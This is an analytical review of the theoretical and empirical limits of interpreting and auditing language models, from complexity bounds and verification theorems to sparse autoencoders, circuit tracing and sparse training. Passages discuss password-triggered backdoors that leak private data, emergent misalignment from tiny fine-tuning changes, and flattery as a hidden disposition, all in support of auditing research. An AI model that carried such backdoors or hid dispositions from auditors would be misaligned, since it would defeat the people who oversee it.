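The theorem determines only the curve's endpoint. Suppose a model follows a short rule on every prompt of 100 tokens except one, which its maker picked at random as a password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying the password takes about 1,660 bits. The rule alone is therefore about 1,660 bits shorter than an exact description, and it is wrong on one prompt in 10^500. An auditor who wants to know how often the model misbehaves can ignore the difference. But if the password makes the model output private data, an auditor trying to establish that the model never does so needs a description that includes those 1,660 bits.

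A larger gap does force more mistakes. Adding a list of corrections makes a flawed description exact. If M's output is a single token, each correction consists of a prompt (1,660 bits) and the right token (17 bits). A description that is a billion bits shorter than K(M) must therefore be wrong on at least about 600,000 prompts, since otherwise the corrected version would be shorter than the shortest program. Out of 10^500 prompts, 600,000 are far too few to hit by chance. The bound also doesn't show which prompts they are, so they could all concern obscure dates or be the cases in which the model deceives.

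Functions with no pattern are at the other extreme. Rao considers a random yes-or-no function on strings of n bits, which is a table of 2^n coin tosses. His counting argument works for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length, and practically any such description is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Compressing the table tenfold therefore makes at least a quarter of the answers wrong. Rao claims the same for practically any description shorter than the table, which is too strong, because a description that stores three-quarters of the table and answers "no" elsewhere is wrong on only about one input in eight.

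The theorem also concerns the model's whole output, which is more than an auditor usually wants to predict. Let R(x) be 1 if the model's answer to x flatters the user, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model recites an encyclopedia accurately but opens every answer with "What a brilliant question!" K(M) is large, but R is 1 for every x, so one sentence describes it. A large K(M) therefore doesn't imply a large K(R). However, K(R) can't be much larger than K(M) plus the length of a program that recognises flattery.

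### Local descriptions and regulation

Rao is more hopeful about descriptions that only have to hold near a chosen input. He assumes that an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and that the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. One can describe such a function everywhere by cutting the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one output value for each. With ten numbers per input, L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this takes 16 slices in each direction, or about a trillion cubes. A single value is enough within 0.1 of the chosen input.

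According to Rao, the length of a local description grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the tolerance. His proof covers only neighbourhoods small enough for his program to use one value throughout. In a larger neighbourhood, the program has to look up a different value for each part, and Rao doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

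A trillion cubes is also the number that one crude method needs for an unfavourable function. A linear function of ten variables satisfies the same assumption, and eleven numbers describe it completely. Rao also shows that the count depends on where the data lie. If inputs have 1,000 coordinates but stay close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. This helps an auditor who restricts a description to the conversations people really have. But prompts are strings of tokens, and adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer, so someone has to define what makes two prompts "near" each other before these results apply to a language model.

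Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. He bases this trilemma on the gap theorem. An unrestricted model's complexity can exceed any limit on what people can understand, so a readable explanation must contain some error. Rao adds that this error stops being negligible as the gap widens, but his proof doesn't establish this. Its only lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between a right and a wrong output on a single input, which doesn't grow with the gap. The trilemma does apply to a regulator who allows no wrong outputs at all, but one who accepts an average error of one in a million can ignore it.

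Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands of complex models, but the article requires "sufficient transparency" in high-risk systems, and transparency can be sufficient without being exact. His objection is stronger against rules that require "full explainability" and state no acceptable error. Taken literally, such a rule requires zero error everywhere, which no description shorter than K(M) bits can achieve.

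### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well in it, people can understand the explanation of the model, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. They use length as a proxy for whether people can understand an explanation, since nobody can understand one that is too long to read.

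Suppose the right answer to a question x is y, and the model gives it probability Q(y | x). A standard code from information theory gives likely answers short codewords, so y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. Someone who has a completely faithful explanation e can reconstruct this code and decode y. The explanation and the codeword together therefore amount to a program that prints y from x, and it can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y | x). Apart from constant and logarithmic terms,

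−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of e ≥ C(y | x).

If the model performs well, the first term is small, so a large C requires a long explanation. For example, explaining a model that reproduces a random 10,000-bit string with certainty takes about 10,000 bits.

A program can always print y by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than y itself. For a single question, then, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens has at most about 17,000 bits, roughly a page of text. The inequality requires an unreadably long explanation only when applied to a great many questions together. For example, if a model can recite a million random ten-digit phone numbers, an explanation of all those answers needs about 33 million bits, because the list contains that much information and no program can shorten it.

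An explanation can be short even when the answers are unpredictable. If a fair coin decides every answer, C is large, but the first term is also large even for the best possible model, which leaves nothing for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang note that if one replaces C with entropy, the usual measure of average unpredictability, the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length. To show that C and entropy can differ, they use an environment with one question whose answer is always the same incompressible string. Explanations have to be long when the model must contain information that nothing shorter can generate, as with the phone numbers. It is far from obvious that a tendency to flatter involves much information of this kind.

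Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, instead of aiming for complete faithfulness. They leave the limits on approximate explanations to future work, although every description an auditor could read is approximate.

### What a verifier can prove

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour. Hasan encodes one interaction (an input, the output and a policy) as a string x. P(x) is the claim that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The verifier is a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Hasan proves that when n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

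The proof is Chaitin's, with P added. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could go through the system's proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement for a given n, and then print the x in that statement. The program needs to contain only the system's rules and n, so its length is a constant plus a small multiple of log n. For large n this is far below n. Since the program prints x, K(x) is also below n, so the statement the system proved is false.

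Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the system fails to prove jointly that x is compliant and that K(x) > n, and it may fail only because it can't prove that K(x) > n. For example, a program can check that an output doesn't contain the word "bomb" by reading it once, even if nobody can prove how complex the output is. The same goes for any policy that a program can decide by a computation that always finishes. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but this also needs a fixed program to check the proofs. If every compliant output had such a proof, that checker would be the complete verifier that Hasan says can't exist.

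An older and firmer limit comes from Henry Gordon Rice, who published a proof in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns only what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't. Suppose a program D could decide whether any given program flatters the user on some input. For any program A and input w, we could write a program B that silently runs A on w and then, if A finishes, flatters the user. B flatters exactly when A finishes on w, so applying D to B would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine this for every A and w, so D can't exist.

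Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run for ever. A model with a maximum input length and a maximum output length always finishes, so an auditor with unlimited time could settle any question about its behaviour by trying every prompt. But the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, by a factor of 100,000 for each extra token. A method that uses the network's structure might be faster, but Katz and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks built from one common type of unit is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest cases. Researchers have still proved such properties of some small models.

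Finding a short mechanistic description faces a similar obstacle. One candidate is the smallest circuit, or subset of components, that produces the model's output on its own. Testing a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but a network with 1,000 components has about 10^301 subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of this search are intractable in multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. On standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in a reasonable time. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

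Some weaker versions of the problem are tractable. A researcher can, for instance, go through the 1,000 components one at a time and remove each one whose loss leaves the output unchanged. This takes about 1,000 runs, but the remaining circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. The hardness results cover all possible networks, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Still, because of these results, failing to find a small circuit is only weak evidence that none exists.

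### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues without information theory for a bolder conclusion, that the valuable abilities of a large language model are precisely the ones that rules can't capture. If people could fully explain the model, some set of human-readable rules would describe what it does on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng infers that rules can't cover everything the model does and that the abilities they miss are the valuable ones.

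The problem is that "human-readable" is ambiguous. If it means that a person can read each rule, then the model's own weights qualify. "Multiply the activation of unit 7 by 0.31 and add it to the input of unit 12" is a readable rule, and several billion rules like it reproduce the model exactly, with all its capabilities. If "human-readable" means that a person can read the entire set, the weights no longer qualify, but the history of expert systems then proves much less, because it covers only the rules that people managed to write by asking experts. Nobody in the 1980s could examine a trained language model, and rules extracted from one might include regularities that no expert could have stated.

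The contradiction also doesn't fully support Cheng's conclusion. If no readable rule set covers everything a model does, the part left out could be a mixture of valuable skill and trivia. Many valuable abilities also follow known rules. For example, it is useful for a model to add long numbers correctly, and schoolchildren learn the rules for doing so.

Cheng illustrates the thesis with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. Ding can't put his skill into words, because the right cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on the blade, the animal and much else, all at once. That seems right about skill, but his customers can check whether he gives them the weight they paid for without describing how he cuts. An auditor of value-laden behaviour is in much the same position. Cheng advises restricting what a model can access rather than relying on its training. Park drew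 a similar lesson from irreducibility, and the advice is sensible whether or not either argument works.

### How many bits does a model hold?

None of these theorems gives the value of K for an actual model, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that K is large, but researchers can measure how much a model stores. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. The improvement in its predictions, counted in bits, measures how much it has stored. As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier trained models on invented biographies, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), and found that a model could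 store about 2 bits of retrievable facts per parameter when it saw each fact about 1,000 times in training.

At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A 20-page statement of a model's values has perhaps 10,000 words, or 60,000 characters. That is 480,000 bits, 60,000 times fewer than the parameters can hold. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night at normal speed would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the person would need about an hour to read the statement and about seven years to read as many bits as the parameters can hold.

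The 3.6 gigabytes figure is a capacity. Morris and colleagues measured capacity using data chosen to fill it, in models with far fewer than 8 billion parameters. A model trained on ordinary text may hold less, because such text is full of patterns, and some of what it holds will be general skill. But if a model has memorised random strings, the figure does limit how short a description can be, because any description that reproduces the strings must be about as long as they are.

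The number of weights overstates a network's complexity, because many different settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures the network's effective complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the fraction of weight settings near the trained one whose loss (the error that training reduces) is at most ε worse. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of a space takes about log₂(1/V) bits, which here is about λ log₂(1/ε). A smaller λ therefore means a shorter description for the same ε. In a conventional statistical model with n parameters, λ is n/2, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

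In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models. They also compressed the models, for example by rounding the weights, and found that the estimates closely tracked how far each model could be compressed before its performance suffered. This links the theory to practical compression, but not to readability. λ also doesn't measure flattery separately from geography, because the loss covers all the text in the test data.

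### Small changes to a large model

The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model can take very little space to write down. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, by adjusting only 200 numbers. A fixed random projection turned these into changes to all the weights. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the resulting model achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

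LoRA, a popular method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, writes the change to a matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices. In its smallest form, rank one, it needs 10,000 numbers to change a matrix of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which has 25 million entries. At 16 bits per number, that is 160,000 bits, a third of the 20-page statement. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a change this small can affect a model's values. They fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and found that a single rank-one change was enough to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

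People's ratings can't add much information either. If raters pick the better answer in each of a million pairs, their choices contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than 0.004% of 3.6 gigabytes. Anyone who has the original model, the pairs of answers and the training code can reconstruct the tuned model from those choices.

But all these descriptions are short only for someone who already has the original model. Ten thousand numbers that make a model give harmful advice don't reveal what the advice will be, because they act on concepts and abilities the model already had. Similarly, nobody could work out from the 20-character prompt "Answer like a pirate" how a particular model would explain income tax in that style. The experiments show that it takes few bits to select a disposition that a model is already capable of. An auditor who wants to predict the resulting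 behaviour without running the model may need a much longer description.

### Facts and dispositions

Most of a model's bits probably hold facts, and its dispositions probably take up comparatively few. Most facts are independent of one another. Knowing the capital of Mongolia doesn't help you work out the boiling point of ethanol, so each fact needs its own bits. A disposition applies across a whole class of situations, so one sentence about it can be enough to predict thousands of answers.

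The evidence for this is indirect. Morris and colleagues measured memory for random strings, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured memory for invented biographies. Neither team divided the contents of an ordinary model into facts and dispositions. The fine-tuning experiments measured only the size of a change, not any dispositions the original model already had.

The division may not be clean, either. Whether a model refuses to explain a chemical synthesis depends partly on whether it recognises the product as dangerous. "It refuses to help with dangerous chemistry" is a short description because the reader already knows, or can look up, which chemistry is dangerous. If the model classifies substances differently from the reader, an accurate description must list each difference as an exception, and that list can grow as long as a list of facts. A tendency to flatter might also vary with the topic,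 the language and the user's apparent age in ways that have no short summary.

An auditor therefore needs Rao's curve for one disposition at a time. It would show how quickly the error in predicting R falls as the description gets longer, for a reader with ordinary human knowledge. Neither K(M) nor the number of bits in the weights determines that curve. To estimate it, somebody has to write descriptions of different lengths and test them on prompts that the writers haven't seen.

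## How do researchers look for simpler structure inside large models, and how much have they found?

Researchers who look for a shorter description inside a model begin by splitting the model into parts. They hope that each part is simple and that only a few matter for any one input, so that a short account of those few is enough to predict what the model does. The methods differ in what counts as a part and in how much of the model they leave out.

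### More concepts than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to examine, and some neurons in image networks have a clear function, such as responding to curves. Most are harder to interpret. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, describe polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as a major obstacle. They define a feature as an interpretable property that the network encodes as a direction in the space of activations rather than in a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features, linked by weights, that carries out a task.

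The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is on, the three products are 1, −½ and −½, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are on together, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement therefore causes few errors as long as the features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that learned geometric arrangements like this when the features were rare enough.

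Larger layers can hold far more features. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by less than 2%, so a layer of that size can hold many more than 4,000 features with little interference. Examining its neurons one at a time will show only mixtures of these features.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder computes a strength for each entry, f = max(0, W₁x + b₁), and a decoder adds up the entries at those strengths to give a reconstruction, x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises

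‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. A researcher then reads the passages that activate an entry and labels the entry, for example as "legal language".

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, interpret this procedure as an attempt at minimum description length. A sender and a receiver who share a dictionary can communicate an activation by naming the active entries and their strengths. Suppose the activation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. With a dictionary of about a million entries, naming 100 active ones takes roughly 1,500 bits, and specifying their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 800. The message is nearly 30 times shorter than the activation, but it omits the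 reconstruction error.

However, the dictionary itself takes up about 8.2 gigabytes at the same precision if it has a million directions of 4,096 numbers each. A model with activations of that width typically has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes, so dictionaries for two of its layers would take about as much space as the whole model. A sparse autoencoder shortens the description of each activation, but once its dictionary is counted, it doesn't provide a compressed description of the model.

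A description that uses few dictionary entries at a time isn't necessarily short. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the training data would reconstruct each one perfectly from a single entry, but nobody would learn anything from it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore counted bits instead of active entries, since naming an entry takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. On images of handwritten digits, the best dictionaries by this measure had entries for line segments, while dictionaries of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments did worse.

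Dictionaries also lose information that the model uses. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions instead of the originals, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the reconstruction error, so the error isn't just noise.

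Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained dictionaries on models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. An automated test rated the entries about as interpretable as those from trained models, and this held across model sizes. One likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. Even a random network produces different activations for "river" and "tax", so a dictionary can have an entry for rivers when the network doesn't use the concept. Entries from trained models were more abstract in some layers, but a readable label on its own is still poor evidence that an entry describes something the model learned.

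In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested dictionaries on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Its baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. No single dictionary entry could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. The team then gave dictionaries a lower priority in its research.

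The model's activations therefore contained a simple direction for harmful intent, which the dictionary had split into pieces. Dictionaries can still be useful, because training a probe requires labelled examples of what one is looking for. Peng and colleagues (2025) argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that dictionaries are better suited to suggesting concepts nobody thought to label. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model needs such suggestions, but would have to test each one by other means.

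### Tracing a single answer

A dictionary for one layer also doesn't show how its features lead to those in the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a "replacement model" that makes those steps visible. In a transformer, attention moves information between token positions, and blocks of neurons process it at each position. The researchers trained a large set of features to reproduce the output of those blocks, again minimising squared error plus a penalty on activity, and then replaced the blocks with the features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones.

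The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active at each token, and an error of 11.5%. When this second replacement ran on its own, its most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. The researchers tested only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest tokens.

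To study a particular prompt, researchers make the replacement model match the original model exactly by copying the attention patterns from the original run and adding back the reconstruction error at each point. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Like the list of corrections in a two-part code, the error nodes make the description exact for that one prompt, but nobody can interpret them.

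In one example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In the paper's attribution graph, Dallas features led to Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

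The researchers tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which would be unexpected if the model used only a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

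Such graphs start out with up to millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the important influence in the graph still came from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|:---:|:---:|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The table shows, on a small scale, how a description's accuracy changes with its length. Going from 55 nodes to 236 makes the graph about four times as large and adds 0.17 to the score. But the table covers only how the model produces one token in answer to one prompt, whereas an auditor wants to predict a disposition across thousands of conversations.

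Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. Some of the failures occur because the method copies the model's attention patterns and so can't explain them. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it shows that the model chose option B because B was marked as the correct answer, but not how the model recognised the right year. The method can also fail on unusual inputs, where an auditor might most want an explanation. When someone used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

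Failing to find a structure is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word that were active before the line began. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model used to study it may have lacked the right feature.

Even on prompts where a graph is informative, the replacement model may reach the same activations as the original by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing a feature in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, they pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Anthropic has released software that draws these graphs for openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*,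 2025), so others can now make such checks too.

### Addition by many small rules

Addition lets researchers compare a model's mechanism with a behaviour that everyone understands. Schoolchildren learn to add two numbers digit by digit and carry the one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features respond to the final digits 6 and 9 and represent a sum ending in 5, while others represent a sum of roughly 92. Together they favour 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place and kept the tens digit. However, suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92.

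Nikankin and colleagues had already found something similar in the neurons of other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they called it a "bag of heuristics" because many neurons each apply a rough rule and their combined outputs produce the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit addition in their 18-layer model. There are only 10,000 such problems, counting every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

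The model's addition can be described in one line, "it adds correctly", plus a list of its mistakes, while a full account of the mechanism has thousands of parts. A person who looked inside the model for the carrying rule would not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't add reliably. The same could be true of values. "It refuses harmful requests" may be an accurate short description even if the refusals come from hundreds of separate detectors. Lindsey and colleagues found that general features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

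Addition is also unusually easy to study because researchers can plot a feature's response to every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on text examples alone. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 + 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels for subtle refusal features to be worse, because nobody can plot a refusal feature's response to every possible request.

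Larger dictionaries also don't necessarily bring features closer to the level of detail a reader cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. They also found that features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which takes time and judgement.

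### Splitting the weights

Dictionaries describe activations, but the weights determine what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun and colleagues introduced a version in which the parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each part should be simple.

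*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, made the method cheaper and easier to tune. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where each part detects one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u). A second network estimates how much each part matters for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method shrinks the parts that supposedly don't matter by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. If the output survives these random deletions, the remaining parts are enough for that input.

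For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each part takes 2,000 numbers, so a decomposition with more than 500 parts is longer than the matrix it describes. As with dictionaries, the explanation of a single input can still be shorter if only a few parts matter for that input. Describing ten parts, for example, takes 20,000 numbers instead of the million in the full matrix.

In both papers, researchers tested the method on small networks whose correct decomposition they already knew, and it recovered the parts they expected. No correct decomposition is known for large language models, so results there can't be checked in the same way. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) worry that a learned decomposition might reflect only the pressure to produce few and simple parts, rather than the model's computation. Heimersheim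 helped to develop the first version of the method. Their paper avoids the problem by studying models that need no decomposition.

### Training models to be simpler

Developers could also train models to be less tangled than ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

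They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

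The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. At the end of the string, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. Freezing everything outside such circuits preserves the model's performance on the task, while removing the circuits severely damages it.

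Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had predicted an unfamiliar failure from a description that took about a day to write, which is much stronger evidence that the description is right than a plausible label would be.

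Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Their results are preliminary.

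A small circuit for one task doesn't explain what its weights do outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore examined weights one at a time, on text resembling the models' whole training data. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text.

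On the text used to write the rules, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in the model from Gao and colleagues, and 12% passed in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. After repeated tests on new text, these figures fell to 15% and 0.4%. In a second pair of models, which differed only in whether they were sparse, the final figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training helps, but at least five in six of the sampled nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Pythia's drop shows that a language model can easily produce an explanation that fits only the examples it was given.

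These rules aren't shorter than the weights they describe either. A nonzero weight and its position take roughly 25 bits to store, while an 80-character rule takes 640 bits. The advantage of the rules is that people can read them, although they describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### A small part with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for a much smaller target, the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The lens reads an activation h by computing

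softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, beyond the current sentence.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output.

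Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions. They usually allow up to 25 words at a time, so the description of an activation shrinks from thousands of numbers to a short list. But the J-space part of the activations typically accounts for a small fraction of their variance, and never more than 10%, so the list is a very poor description by squared error, the standard used for sparse autoencoders.

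The J-space affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. The researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6% or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Replacing the J-space part with that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder by an equal amount did so in only 5%. A description that perfectly reproduced only the remainder would therefore have a low average error but miss most of what determines the answer.

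This test somewhat favours the lens, because the researchers built the lens to find directions that affect the model's words and then measured the model's words. Other tasks provide stronger evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, a model that couldn't use its J-space still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but lost its more advanced reasoning. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It might also miss a habit such as a slightly flattering tone, which could belong to the fluent, automatic processing outside the J-space.

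### One network, several explanations

Suppose a method does find a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Another circuit might reproduce it equally well. Imagine a network that must report whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, where on is 1 and off is 0. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = a + b, h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1).

The network answers yes if ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄) is greater than ¼. If we delete h₃ and h₄, then h₁ and h₂ still give the right answer in all four cases by checking whether one switch is on without the other. If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, h₃ and h₄ also give the right answer every time, by counting the switches that are on and subtracting two if both are. A researcher looking for a sufficient circuit could report either algorithm, depending on which units the search removes first.

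The difference matters when the inputs change. If a faulty switch sends the value 2 while the other is off, the full network outputs yes, as the first account predicts, but the counting account predicts no.

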